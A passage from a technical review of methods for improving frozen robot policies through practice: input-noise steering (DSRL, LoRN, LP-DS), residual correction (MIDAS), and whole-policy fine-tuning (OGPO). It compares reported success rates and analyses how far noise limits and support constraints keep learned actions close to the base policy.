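| LoRN on GR00T N1.7, cube into bowl | 0/10 | 6/10 | 1% |
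| LoRN on GR00T N1.7, marker into cup | 0/10 | 4/10 | 9% |
| LoRN on fine-tuned π0.5, hand over a cube | 3/10 | 8/10 | 7% |

The steered policy did better in all eight cases, which is good evidence that steering works on hardware, even allowing for researchers' tendency to publish their successes. The size of each gain is much less certain. For example, a policy that succeeds in 9 of 10 trials could have a true success rate from about 60% to 98%. The spoon result alone would not be convincing.

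Wagenmaker and colleagues also steered a WidowX arm whose base policy had learned from more than 60,000 recorded trajectories of many tasks. Success rates rose significantly for picking up a mushroom (20 trials), closing a drawer (10 trials) and stacking blocks (10 trials).

On the cube and WidowX tasks, Wagenmaker and colleagues compared DSRL with RLPD, which trains a new policy on a mix of earlier data and fresh practice. RLPD scored 0 out of 10 on the cube task, both with and without a person stepping in to correct the robot during training. It didn't learn the WidowX tasks either. These results show how valuable a pretrained policy is when the robot has only about 40 episodes to learn a task. Whether steering beats fine-tuning remains untested here, because RLPD's policy started from scratch and the robot experiments didn't include fine-tuning the base policy's weights.

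DSRL trained on the physical robots, while the LP-DS and LoRN policies trained in simulation and then ran on the robot without further training. Training in simulation avoids resets and early failures on the hardware, but it requires a simulation that is close enough to the real scene. Simsir and Oguz ran five trials of the cube task at each of eight starting positions. Liu and colleagues rebuilt a two-armed robot station in simulation and varied the cube's position by up to 5 cm and its angle by up to 45°. They trained three noise policies for each task and chose one of the three to run on the robot.

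The base policy for the cube and marker tasks was GR00T N1.7, an NVIDIA VLA used without any training on those tasks. In simulation, it put the cube in the bowl 19.2% of the time. LoRN raised this to 43.8% and DSRL to 29.7%. On the marker task, success rose from 3.8% to 39.6% with LoRN and 28.2% with DSRL. On the physical robot, DSRL succeeded in 4 of 10 trials on each task, so LoRN's lead of two trials with the cube could easily be due to chance.

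GR00T's failure in all ten unsteered cube trials doesn't prove that it couldn't do the task, because a policy with a 19.2% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 12% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that GR00T already had useful behaviour that random noise didn't reliably bring out, and the simulation results support this.

### Steering a policy that responds slowly

Large policies take time to compute an action. π0 needs about 100 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, and some other open VLAs need more than 300. If the robot waits for each computation, it moves in stops and starts. Computing the next action chunk while the robot carries out the current one avoids these pauses, but the policy then works from an outdated camera image.

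Working ahead also breaks an assumption behind noise steering. The result of choosing w then depends on what the robot does before the new chunk begins, which an outdated observation doesn't include. The same observation and w can therefore lead to different outcomes for reasons missing from the critic's input.

Zhu, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act While Waiting*, fix this by giving the noise policy two more inputs. The first is the list of actions that the robot will carry out while it waits. The second is a newer observation than the one the VLA uses. The VLA runs a large vision-language network first and needs the noise only when a smaller network starts turning it into actions, so the noise policy can use an observation taken just before the smaller network starts. Their robot carried out 60 actions per second. When the new chunk began, the VLA's observation was 10 steps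 old (about 167 milliseconds), and the noise policy's was 7 steps old (about 117 milliseconds).

They tested this on two UR5e arms with a fine-tuned π0.5. The tasks were to push a power connector onto two pins, put a shoe in a narrow bag, and pick up a bag with both arms and stand it in the right place. The success rate rose from around 40% to nearly 100% on all three after 100 to 125 episodes. Without the extra inputs, DSRL struggled to reach 80% in the same time on the connector and bag-placement tasks, and took almost twice as long on the shoe task. The connector and shoe tasks needed only the list of pending actions, but bag placement also needed the newer observation.

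These success rates are averages over the last ten training episodes. Even ten successes in a row are compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%, so "nearly 100%" is a rough figure. The connector task still shows that steering can work on a task that requires precise alignment.

### Steering the predicted video

On world-action models, steering the video noise raised success much more than steering the action noise. Liu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and task, with three training seeds each. Average success was 43.0% for the base policies, 50.1% with DSRL on the action noise and 69.2% with LoRN on the video noise.

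LoRN has much less of an advantage over DSRL when both steer the action noise of a smaller policy. On π0 and the RoboMimic diffusion policies, LoRN's final success rate was within three percentage points of DSRL's on every task, although LoRN usually improved faster at the start. LoRN led on both π0.5 tasks. Most of its gain on world-action models therefore seems to come from choosing the more influential input and steering it within the range the model can handle.

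This gain takes a lot of practice. Most runs on Cosmos3-Edge had a budget of 1.5 million simulated steps, and each took 36 to 64 hours on two GPUs. At 15 actions per second, a physical robot would need 28 hours for 1.5 million steps, not counting resets, compared with about 12 minutes for the 11,000 steps of the toaster task. Training in simulation is therefore the realistic option for these models. Liu and colleagues tested only VLAs on physical robots, so their results for video noise come only from simulation.

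### When the base policy has seen one demonstration

Steering did far worse in the experiments of *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, which start from a single demonstration of each new task. The base model, π0.5, failed completely on all ten tasks of LIBERO-Long, a set of longer household tasks. Fine-tuning it on one demonstration per task raised average success to 33.5%. The researchers then froze this policy and let DSRL and several other methods practise with it. They did the same on RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark:

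| Method | What it learns from practice | LIBERO-Long | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration, no practice | Nothing | 33.5% | 22.2% |
| DSRL | Which noise to choose | 33.5% | 19.1% |
| Filtered behavioural cloning | To imitate its own successes | 39.0% | 34.0% |
| DICE-RL | How to correct the action | 89.3% | 69.3% |
| MIDAS | How to correct the action | 91.2% | 89.3% |

The figures are averages over three seeds. The RoboCasa column covers three tasks and leaves out a fourth that defeated every method.

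DSRL changed success rates on individual tasks, but the changes cancelled out on average. For example, success at moving a moka pot to the stove rose from 84% to 92%, while success at putting a mug in the microwave fell from 64% to 50.7%.

MIDAS, the method that the researchers developed, trains a small network that takes the state and the base policy's proposed action and outputs the action to execute. It works as follows:

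1. Train the small network to copy the base policy's proposals, so that the robot's behaviour hardly changes at first.
2. Train a critic on the demonstration and some practice episodes, using successful episodes more often than they occur.
3. Sample several actions from the small network and move them in the direction that raises the critic's estimate: a* = a + η·∇a Q(s, a), where η is the step size.
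4. Train the small network to output the improved actions, and repeat steps 2 to 4 as the robot collects more experience.

Because the network outputs a complete action, that action can be far from the base policy's proposal. One test compared 33 sampled actions from each method at a critical moment in one LIBERO-Long task. The smallest distance to the base policy's actions was 0.024 for DSRL, which failed, and 4.5 for MIDAS, which succeeded. This suggests that the base policy rarely or never produced the action the robot needed. However, the test covers only one moment, and 33 samples can't rule out that a rare noise vector would have worked.

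A policy fine-tuned on one demonstration is close to a worst case for steering, since changing its input noise may hardly change its action. The earlier cube policy had only ten demonstrations, but they were apparently varied enough for steering to work. Part of MIDAS's lead may also come from how it handles rare successes, since it did worse when the researchers stopped oversampling them.

MIDAS also worked on a physical two-armed robot, again with one demonstration per task. Success at sorting two blocks rose from 40% to 67%, and success at putting a knife and a donut on a plate rose from 27% to 80% after five to six hours of practice. Each figure comes from 15 trials, so the gain on the blocks could be chance, while the gain on the plate task probably isn't. The researchers didn't test steering on this robot.

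On five of the LIBERO-Long tasks, MIDAS averaged 88.7% with the objects in their usual places but 0% after two objects swapped positions.

### Why residual correction gives mixed results

MIDAS and DICE-RL are forms of residual correction, which did poorly in several other comparisons. RESIP couldn't significantly improve π0 on the tasks where DSRL succeeded. Simsir and Oguz tried a version of LP-DS that added its learned shift to the finished action instead of the noise. On Walker2D this version improved a little and then levelled off, while the original kept improving and reached a much higher return. Zhu and colleagues also found residual correction weaker than their version of DSRL in simulation, even though the correction could respond to a fresh observation at every step.

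A likely explanation is that the two approaches are good at different kinds of change. Suppose a robot usually picks up a mug by its handle but needs to take it by the rim, 8 cm away. If the base policy sometimes grasps the rim, a different noise vector can produce the entire movement, including the right approach angle and finger position. A residual of at most 1 cm can't move the gripper that far, and a larger one would have to learn the rim grasp from scratch. In the earlier gripper example, the gripper missed by 10 mm and changing the noise could shift it by at most 3 mm, so a small residual could correct the miss but noise steering couldn't.

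The results mostly fit this explanation. π0 had seen many tasks in pretraining and already succeeded at the LIBERO task about 20% of the time, so it probably had useful movements to choose from. After one demonstration, π0.5 often approached the correct object in the correct order but failed at alignment and grasping. The details of each method matter too. RESIP and MIDAS differ in much more than where they apply a correction, so MIDAS's success doesn't mean that every residual method would have worked.

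The choice between steering and residual correction therefore depends on whether the error is larger than the variation in the base policy's actions, not on precision alone. Zhu and colleagues' robot learned to insert a connector through steering, presumably because some of its ordinary attempts were already accurate enough.

### Fine-tuning the whole policy

Off-policy generative policy optimization (OGPO), from the 2026 paper *OGPO*, changes all the base policy's weights but tries to use as little robot practice as steering does. It relies on generating more actions on a computer, which takes far fewer resources than moving a robot.

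Like DPPO, it treats the denoising steps as a series of small decisions. DPPO joins these to the robot's own decisions in one long problem, so it must run the robot to find out how a series of denoising steps turned out. OGPO learns a critic from stored episodes and uses its estimate as the reward at the end of denoising. An update goes like this:

1. Take a state s from the replay buffer.
2. Run the current policy's denoising process several times from s, which gives several candidate actions.
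3. Ask the critic for the value of each action, and subtract the group's average to get each action's advantage, A.
4. Change the weights so that the denoising steps behind better-than-average actions become more likely, and those behind worse ones less likely.

Suppose four candidate actions have estimated values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. Subtracting their average, 0.4, gives advantages of −0.2, −0.1, 0 and 0.3. The update makes the last action more likely and the first two less likely, without moving the robot.

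To keep the update small, OGPO uses PPO's clipping rule. It multiplies together the changes in probability of all the denoising steps:

ρ = product over all steps of (new probability of the step / old probability of the step)

It then maximizes the average of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits and ε sets their width. If each of ten steps becomes 2% more likely, ρ is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22. With ε = 0.2, a good action gains nothing from a ratio above 1.2, so the update has no reason to push it further.

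OGPO has to add Gaussian noise to each flow step to give the step a probability. This means it doesn't need to send gradients back through the whole denoising chain or rely on the critic's gradient with respect to the action, which can be inaccurate when the robot touches objects.

In the researchers' experiments, OGPO did far better than steering and residual correction on tasks that included precise insertion and dexterous control. It also brought weak base policies to nearly full success without any expert demonstrations in the replay buffer during practice. The researchers argue that steering and residual correction learn quickly when the base policy already covers the best actions, but struggle to discover new behaviour.

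That agrees with the one-demonstration results. It is also more credible because Nakamoto, Gupta and Levine worked on both DSRL and OGPO. Simsir and Oguz's finding that steering beat fine-tuning on Adroit doesn't contradict it, since they compared LP-DS with DPPO, IDQL and DQL, but not with OGPO.

OGPO needs full access to the weights and enough memory to train them, so it can't be used on a model behind an API, and using it on a large VLA takes a lot of memory. It also depends heavily on its critic, because the denoising updates use the critic's estimates as their only reward. Errors in those estimates can change the policy itself, whereas a bad noise policy leaves the base policy intact and is easy to remove.

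### Adding a control inside the frozen policy

Zhang and colleagues try a middle course in *Beyond Noise Steering*. Their method, dual-latent space reinforcement learning (DLSRL), trains an actor that outputs the input noise w and a second vector, u. A small network turns u into a set of features f, which the method adds to the signals inside the frozen policy:

new h = h + λ·f

Here h is the output of a Transformer block in the policy at the positions that represent actions, and λ sets the strength of the change. DLSRL adds the same f after each selected block at every denoising step.

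The noise mainly determines which overall behaviour the policy produces, while f can adjust the movement while the policy is generating it. To train both, DLSRL extends DSRL-NA by adding f as a second input to the noise critic.

On six LIBERO tasks with π0, episodes were on average 15% to 25% shorter with DLSRL than with DSRL. For example, putting cream cheese on a tray took an average of 157 steps instead of 203. Zhang and colleagues also report faster learning, with competitive final success. The gain is therefore mostly in speed, and the tests don't show whether the extra control could fix a policy trained on one demonstration.

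DLSRL needs access to the network's internals, so it loses one of the main practical advantages of noise steering. With f in the network, it may also output actions that the base policy could not have produced with any w.

### Choosing a method

The results suggest different starting points for different situations:

| Situation | What to try first |
|---|---|
| The base policy sometimes succeeds, and its actions vary near the point of failure | Noise steering |
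| It goes to the right place but misses by more than its actions vary | Residual correction |
| It never makes a sensible attempt | Supervised fine-tuning on varied demonstrations, then steering |
| It is a world-action model and a good simulation is available | LoRN on whichever noise input moves the actions more |
| Steering has stopped improving, and the weights and enough GPU memory are available | OGPO or another method that fine-tunes the whole policy |

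A success rate of around 20% or more is a good starting point for steering, since DSRL made large gains from there on both simulated and physical robots. Steering can also work from a lower rate. LoRN started from 3.8% on the marker task, although it trained for a million simulated steps. In only a few dozen episodes on a physical robot, a policy that succeeds 4% of the time may produce too few successes to learn from.

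Access to the policy can limit which methods are possible, regardless of how well they perform. If a vendor offers only an interface that returns actions, users can train a residual that adjusts those actions, but they can steer the policy only if the interface also accepts noise. Some residual methods, including MIDAS, also use the VLA's internal features. MIDAS learned more slowly when it used features from a general-purpose vision model instead.

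If the base policy is slow enough to make the robot pause, adding Zhu and colleagues' extra inputs is worth trying before attributing poor results to the noise policy.

Liu and colleagues' handover task is a good example of when to fine-tune first. One arm had to pick up a cube and pass it to the other, which then put it in a bowl. The released π0.5 failed in all 120 simulated episodes and all ten physical trials, so a noise policy would have had little or no successful behavior to build on. Fine-tuning on 50 scripted demonstrations from simulation raised success to 43.6% in simulation and 3 in 10 on the robot. Liu and colleagues then froze the fine-tuned policy and trained LoRN on its action noise, which raised success to 73.6% in simulation and 8 in 10 on the robot.

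On this task, the noise policy received small rewards for holding the cube, lifting it, passing it over and placing it, and its critics had access to the objects' exact positions during training. It also trained for 3 million simulated steps. Someone with only a success signal and a physical robot should not expect the same result.

The number of demonstrations probably matters as well. Steering worked here after fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations, but it failed on average in the LIBERO-Long tests after fine-tuning on only one. The tasks and methods differ too much to say how many demonstrations are enough. With only one, residual correction has worked better.

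Whichever method you choose, it is best to plan the final test before training begins. About a dozen trials per policy are usually enough to detect an improvement in success rate from 20% to 80%. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 80% with the same reliability takes 80 to 90 trials per policy, far more than any of the physical experiments above used.

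## Whether a frozen policy confines optimization to learned actions

The base policy's limits somewhat reduce how well steering performs, but they may also act as a safeguard. Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that a diffusion policy trained in the standard way outputs only actions like those in its training data, so any noise vector must decode to such an action. Reinforcement learning can then optimize the noise freely, without the explicit penalty that other methods use to keep a policy close to its training data.

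They make this argument for offline reinforcement learning, with the base policy and the noise policy trained on the same fixed dataset. Elsewhere in the paper they are more cautious, acknowledging that the actions may not match the demonstrator's distribution once the noise is no longer Gaussian, and that the base policy may be unreliable on noise it rarely saw in training.

### Why offline methods restrict actions

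A critic learns partly from its own estimates, because the target for one action includes the estimated value of the next. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, analyse how errors spread this way. Let ζₖ(s, a) be the critic's total error after k rounds of updates, and δₖ(s, a) the new error from round k. Then

ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)]

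The problem arises because taking the maximum selects the actions that the critic overestimates. When Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on expert recordings of HalfCheetah, the critic predicted very high returns while the actual returns were negative. Adding more recordings didn't help.

Their remedy is a support constraint with a threshold. Let β be the behaviour policy, meaning whoever or whatever produced the data. The new policy π must satisfy

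π(a | s) = 0 whenever β(a | s) < ε

Above the threshold, π may give an action any probability. Kumar and colleagues prefer this to matching β's probabilities, because a policy forced to resemble a nearly random β would itself be nearly random, even if the data contained enough information to do much better. A low ε admits actions on which the critic has little data, but a high ε may exclude the best action.

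In the mug example, suppose the rim grasp, which the base policy takes 10% of the time, has an advantage 1 unit higher than the handle grasp. A common KL-regularized update weights each action by β(a | s)·exp(advantage), so the rim gets a weight of 0.1 × 2.72 = 0.27 and the handle gets 0.9. The new policy then takes the rim 23% of the time. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes a support-based alternative that cancels β from the weights and requires only that β is not zero. Under that rule, the new policy takes the rim 73% of the time.

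Support constraints are hard to enforce. Kumar and colleagues constrained a statistical distance between samples from the two policies, but Zhou and colleagues note that in practice the learned policy almost never satisfies that constraint. In *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue that divergence penalties don't match the definition of support. For example, some measure how far probability has to move, so they penalize a grasp 5 mm beside the handle only slightly, even if nobody ever grasps there.

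Wu and colleagues instead estimate β's density with a variational autoencoder and add a penalty of −λ·ln β(a | s). They constrain only the average over states, since a separate constraint for every state would be impractical. This penalty is closer to the definition, but it still favours common actions over rare ones inside the support. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes this preference by setting the penalty to zero inside the support and to λ outside it.

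Noise steering looks more convenient than these methods because it needs no density estimate or penalty weight. The decoder supplies the constraint. Zhou and colleagues argue that likely latents decode to likely actions, but this holds only on average, so a likely latent can still decode to an unlikely action.

### The base policy's errors are reachable too

In a given state s, the set of actions that steering can produce is F(s, w) over all allowed noise inputs w. Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026) call this set the policy-induced action space in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization*. Whether these actions resemble the demonstrations depends on how well the base policy learned the demonstrated behavior.

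A frozen policy almost unavoidably maps some noise to actions in the gaps between demonstrated ones. F is usually continuous, so small changes in w produce small changes in the action, and the allowed noise forms one connected region. If one noise vector gives a handle grasp and another gives a rim grasp, moving gradually between them moves the action continuously from one grasp to the other. In one dimension, the action must pass through the midpoint, a grasp no demonstrator used. In more dimensions, it may go around the midpoint, but it must still cross the gap somewhere.

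How much noise leads into the gap depends on how steep F is. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, studied networks that turn Gaussian noise directly into data. Suppose the data consist of two Gaussian clusters a distance d apart, each with standard deviation σ, and one cluster holds a share p of the data. A network that reproduces this distribution exactly must have a maximum slope L of at least

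L ≥ σ · exp( d²/(8σ²) − z²/2 )

where z is the standard Gaussian value below which a share p of draws fall. For the mug, put the clusters at −1 and +1 with σ = 0.25, so d = 2, and let the handle's share be 90%, so z = 1.28. The slope must then reach about 330.

A smoother network puts too much probability in the gap. If its slope never exceeds 10 and it still puts 90% of its grasps on the handle side of −0.25, another theorem in the paper implies that at least 0.85% of its grasps fall between −0.25 and 0.25, compared with 0.13% of the demonstrator's.

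Multi-step samplers have an advantage because they can build a steep slope from moderate steps. Ten steps that each stretch the noise by a factor of 1.8 give a combined slope above 330. Salmona and colleagues found in experiments that diffusion models could reproduce separated clusters while the underlying network stayed fairly smooth. With a slope this steep, the region of noise that leads into the gap is tiny, about 0.008 wide for the mug, so a noise policy that keeps some randomness would rarely hit it. One-step policies must produce the whole slope in a single pass, so gap actions are more of a concern for them.

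Limiting the noise doesn't solve the problem. In the mug example, the gap lies near w = 1.28, inside a box with b = 1.5. Any range of noise that includes both grasps also includes the boundary between them. In one dimension, an action's density is the density of its noise divided by the slope of F, so ordinary noise can decode to a very unusual action where F is steep. At the midpoint between the two grasps, the action density is about 2,700 times lower than at the centre of the handle cluster.

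Patil and colleagues found behaviour outside the demonstrations in a simple simulated task. A robot had to reach a finish line past three rows of obstacles, and the demonstrations used two routes. The trained policy sometimes took others. When Patil and colleagues ran it with 300 constant noise vectors, a few produced a route that they say "lacks support in the demonstration data itself". Someone who wanted that route could pick one of those vectors.

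This is strong evidence that the base policy's behaviour goes beyond the demonstrations, but weaker evidence that its individual actions do, because a new route can be made of familiar movements in a new order. Patil and colleagues also conclude that steering cannot go beyond what the frozen policy can already do. The two findings are compatible, since the policy had learned to do something its demonstrators had not shown.

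The choice of input noise can also reproduce the base policy's failures. The golden-ticket search found one noise vector that succeeded in only 2 of 50 cube episodes. If the demonstrations were all successful, "in-distribution" can't mean "as competent as the demonstrator".

### A rare action can become the usual one

Even if the base policy had learned the demonstrations perfectly, a noise policy could still change how often each action is taken. Suppose the base policy takes a certain action 1% of the time in some state, perhaps because one operator had an odd habit. A noise policy can learn to take that action every time. As with the rim grasp, a support constraint allows this without penalty, while the KL divergence from the base policy is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats.

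The divergences add up over an episode. A robot that always chooses an action its base policy takes 1% of the time diverges from that policy by 92 nats over 20 decisions. The base policy would make the same 20 choices about once in 10⁴⁰ episodes. With a limit of 1 nat per decision, the robot could choose the 1% action at most 36% of the time.

Gradual learning can produce the same result. *PIQL* (2025) points out that reweighting actions by exp(advantage/λ) never changes the support, because the weights are always positive. But if each round multiplies the odds of the 1% action by e, which looks like a moderate update, the action's probability reaches 60% after five rounds and 99.6% after ten.

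This freedom is why a support constraint is preferable, and it accounts for much of what steering achieves. A policy that succeeds 20% of the time can improve to 90% only if its rare successes become common. But the constraint allows rare mistakes as well as rare successes, and only the reward and the critic separate the two.

A threshold on action probability would restore some control. With ε at 5%, the action with 1% probability would fall outside the support. Noise steering limits the noise but sets no such threshold on actions.

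### How much of the work the noise limit does

If every noise vector decoded to a safe action, the limit on w would hardly matter, and a wide box would be at least as good as a narrow one. DSRL's offline results suggest otherwise. On the ten OGBench tasks, where the noise policy learned only from recorded data, Wagenmaker and colleagues tuned the box width b, which they call the "degree of conservatism", for each task:

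| Task | DSRL | Best rival | Box width b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot, large maze | 40% | 91% | 1.25 |
| Ant robot, giant maze | 0% | 27% | 1.25 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 34% | 69% | 0.5 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 10% | 7% | 0.75 |
| Ant robot, soccer | 28% | 39% | 0.75 |
| Move one cube | 93% | 97% | 0.5 |
| Move two cubes | 53% | 36% | 1.5 |
| Several objects in a scene | 88% | 76% | 0.75 |
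| 3×3 puzzle | 0% | 16% | 0.5 |
| 4×4 puzzle | 37% | 26% | 0.5 |

DSRL has the highest average score on four of the ten tasks. Averaged over all ten, it scores 38.3%, and flow Q-learning (FQL), which uses an explicit penalty to stay close to the data, scores 38.5%. Overall, steering therefore did about as well as the penalty. DSRL also used ten critics, while each rival used two. Its results varied widely across the four seeds, with a standard deviation of 29 points on the large ant maze.

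The study that supplied the rivals' scores also tuned settings for each task, so tuning b this way doesn't make the comparison unfair. But DSRL still had a setting for conservatism, through the bound on its noise. At b = 0.5, which worked best on four tasks, a Gaussian noise entry would fall inside the box only 38% of the time.

Noise outside the narrow boxes may have produced bad actions, or the problem may have been errors in the noise critic, which is easier to train on a smaller range of noise. Either way, freezing the policy was not enough by itself.

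*Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* tests this more directly. It compares its method, LPS, which holds the noise at its typical norm, with two alternatives on OGBench manipulation tasks. In the first, pretraining used ordinary Gaussian noise and the actor had no limit. The norm grew during training and performance dropped significantly. Performance also dropped in the second, where both networks used noise limited to ±2. The actor often got stuck near the boundary, where the function that enforces the limit is almost flat and passes on very little gradient. All versions used the same kind of frozen decoder and task, so the shape of the allowed noise made a large difference.

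The researchers also varied a regularization weight α from 0.01 to 300 and found that LPS and their version of DSRL were much less sensitive to it than a penalty-based method. Neither steering method normally has such a weight, so the researchers applied α to the loss that trains the base policy. The result is less informative than it looks, because changing α there affects how strongly the base policy learns from each batch but doesn't loosen any limit on the noise.

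Their version of DSRL did poorly on the tasks with two cubes, where Wagenmaker and colleagues had reported 53%. Their setup differed in using chunks of five actions, several goals per task and a base policy that trained alongside the critics. On a physical robot with 50 demonstrations per task and no practice, DSRL improved on imitation in the simpler tasks but failed all 20 attempts to plug in a light bulb. The unsteered policies did better on that task, so a support constraint evidently doesn't prevent steering from making a policy worse.

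The clearest sign that the noise limit matters comes from world-action models. Liu and colleagues saw Cosmos3-Edge fail with the same frozen weights once the noise norm was more than 5% off.

### What a limit on the noise allows

Suppose the base policy's noise is a single standard Gaussian number, and the policy reaches around an object from the far side whenever that number exceeds 1.645, which happens in 5% of draws. If the noise policy can only choose values between −b and b, with b = 1.5, it can never produce this action.

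Now let the noise have 28 entries, as in the small RoboMimic policies, and let the action depend on

m = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₂₈) / √28

This m is also a standard Gaussian variable, so the action again has a probability of 5% and a threshold of 1.645. But a noise policy can set every entry to 1.5, which gives m = 1.5 × √28 ≈ 7.9. Random noise reaches this value with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. The same box that blocked a 5% action in one dimension therefore allows noise so extreme that the base policy was almost never trained on anything like it.

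Fixing the norm at its typical value reduces the reach but doesn't remove the problem, because it limits the total length of the noise but doesn't limit how much of that length points in one direction. The largest possible m is then √28 ≈ 5.3, which random noise exceeds with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For π0, whose noise has 1,600 entries, the same rule would allow an m of 40.

If the action depended on only one of the 28 entries, the box would block it as before. Box width therefore doesn't correspond to any particular probability of an action. The box may exclude a fairly common action while allowing an extremely rare one, depending on how the base policy uses its noise.

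LP-DS limits the size of the shift instead. In the one-entry case, the noise policy adds a shift Δ to each Gaussian draw ε, and the average of Δ² can be at most 0.35. The simplest choice is a constant shift of √0.35 ≈ 0.59. The action then occurs whenever ε exceeds 1.645 − 0.59 ≈ 1.05, so its probability rises from 5% to about 15%.

However, the shift in LP-DS may also depend on ε, and this makes the limit much looser. Consider this rule:

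- If ε is already above 1.645, leave it alone.
- If it is between 0.18 and 1.645, move it just past 1.645.
- If it is below 0.18, leave it alone.

The average squared shift is again 0.35, but the action's probability is about 43%. Most of the constant shift is wasted because it moves every draw, and only about 10% of them cross the threshold as a result. The second rule moves only the 38% of draws that need the smallest shift to cross.

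For each noise draw, Simsir and Oguz train the shift to maximize estimated value minus a multiple of the squared shift. If the critic is accurate and only this action is rewarded, the best solution has exactly the form of the second rule. A trained network would probably only approximate it, since critics tend to smooth out sharp thresholds.

### What a true KL limit guarantees

The KL divergence estimate behind LP-DS is exact for the constant shift, at ½ × 0.35 = 0.175 nats. It fails completely for the second rule because it requires a shift that changes only slowly with ε, and this rule's shift falls by one unit for every unit that ε rises. The rule puts 38% of all draws at practically a single value, to which a Gaussian gives almost no probability, so the true divergence grows without limit as those draws become more concentrated.

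A true KL limit on the noise would carry over to the actions, as noted earlier, by what is called the data-processing inequality. In any one state,

D(steered actions ‖ base actions) ≤ D(steered noise ‖ Gaussian noise)

One can apply the inequality again to a yes-or-no question about the action, such as whether the robot reached around the far side. If the answer is yes with probability p under the base policy and q after steering, then

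q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D

where D is the divergence of the noise. With p = 5% and D = 0.175, q can be at most 22%. No choice of noise can beat this, however the base policy uses its noise. Reaching 43% requires a divergence of at least 0.63 nats, more than three times the limit.

| Limit in the one-dimensional example | Highest probability of the 5% action |
|---|---|
| Box with b = 1.5 | 0% |
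| Constant shift, squared size 0.35 | 15% |
| True KL limit of 0.175 nats | 22% |
| Noise-dependent shift, average squared size 0.35 | 43% |
| Support constraint alone | 100% |

The guarantee is relative to the base policy's actions, not the demonstrators', so steering may still raise the frequency of a base-policy mistake from 5% to 22%. The guarantee also applies to each state separately, but LP-DS limits only an average over states.

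A limit of D nats also becomes useless when D is large, because it can't stop a noise policy from always choosing an action that the frozen policy chooses with a probability of e⁻ᴰ or more. The divergence can easily become large when the noise has many dimensions. Suppose a noise policy keeps all 28 entries centred on zero but with a standard deviation of 0.24 instead of 1. Its noise stays close to zero, yet the divergence is about 27 nats, enough in principle to make a one-in-500-billion action certain. The actual divergence of the actions may be much smaller, since many noise vectors can decode to the same action. A noise policy that always outputs exactly 1.6 for the mug has an infinite divergence in noise, but always taking the rim gives a divergence of only 2.3 nats in actions.

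Liu and colleagues report that the released LP-DS code averages over entries. If 0.35 is such an average, a constant shift spread equally over all 28 entries would raise the action's probability from 5% to 93%.

### Ordinary actions can lead to unfamiliar states

Everything so far concerns one decision in one state. But each action changes the state, and a series of individually normal actions can take the robot to a state that no demonstration reached.

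Suppose the base policy moves a robot's arm sideways by w centimetres at each decision, where w is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A noise policy that always outputs w = 1.5 moves the arm 1.5 cm each time. One such movement isn't unusual, since about 7% of the base policy's movements are at least that far in that direction. But after 25 decisions the arm is 37.5 cm from the start. Under the base policy, its position at that point would have a standard deviation of 5 cm, so 37.5 cm is 7.5 standard deviations from the mean. This is the same calculation as for the diagonal of the box, with decisions in place of noise entries.

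A real base policy would probably counteract this, because it observes the scene again before every decision. If the demonstrations include recoveries from such positions, its movements there will tend to lead back, whatever the noise. If they don't, it extrapolates from other states. A state that no demonstrator visited has no demonstrated actions, so "in-distribution" has no meaning for the policy's output there.

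Kumar and colleagues connect support to states in a theorem. They use a coefficient C that measures how far the states a policy can visit may differ from those in the data. For policies that choose only actions above the threshold ε, they prove

C ≤ C(β) · [ 1 + γ(1 − ε) / ((1 − γ)·f) ]

where C(β) is the coefficient for the behaviour policy itself and f is the smallest share of the data in any state that the allowed actions can reach. The bound is finite as long as the data include all of those states. It can still be enormous. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and a state that makes up 0.1% of the data, the factor in brackets is about 98,000.

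With a small dataset, f is likely to be zero, and the bound then gives no assurance. If reaching a state takes two particular choices, and demonstrators make each one independently 1% of the time, the state appears in about one demonstration in 10,000. Even a dataset of 1,000 demonstrations would have less than a 10% chance of including it, but a noise policy can reach it in every episode.

Offline training doesn't reveal this problem. Zhou and colleagues note that unfamiliar states don't occur during training, because every state comes from the dataset. This keeps the critic's task manageable, but the robot then first encounters unfamiliar states in use. A noise policy trained online does visit such states, and its critic learns from what happens next, though this practice can itself cause harm. This is a reason to trust online steering more than offline steering, at least for outcomes that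 the reward measures.

Chen and colleagues treat the two levels separately. Their method, INSPO, chooses noise while the robot is running, so that a frozen one-step policy can respect conditions that were absent from its demonstrations, such as a new obstacle. They hold that optimizing the noise keeps actions within the policy-induced distribution. But a perfectly ordinary movement can hit an obstacle that wasn't there before, so they also check where the actions would take the robot. For each decision, INSPO does the following:

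1. Start with a set of noise vectors, half of them kept from the previous decision and the rest drawn from a Gaussian.
2. Generate an action chunk from each, and use a model of the robot's dynamics to predict the resulting states.
3. Add up the penalties for any predicted violation, plus a penalty of (‖w‖²/N − 1)² that keeps the noise near its typical norm.
4. Adjust each vector to reduce its total, and repeat until at least one gives a safe result for the actions the robot is about to execute, or until the steps run out.
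5. Among the safe vectors, use the one that moved least from its original value.

Chen and colleagues tested INSPO on pushing a T-shaped block around an obstacle, on the Can task with an obstacle and a required gripper orientation, and on LIBERO with π0.5. It succeeded more often and broke fewer constraints than best-of-N sampling or correcting the finished action.

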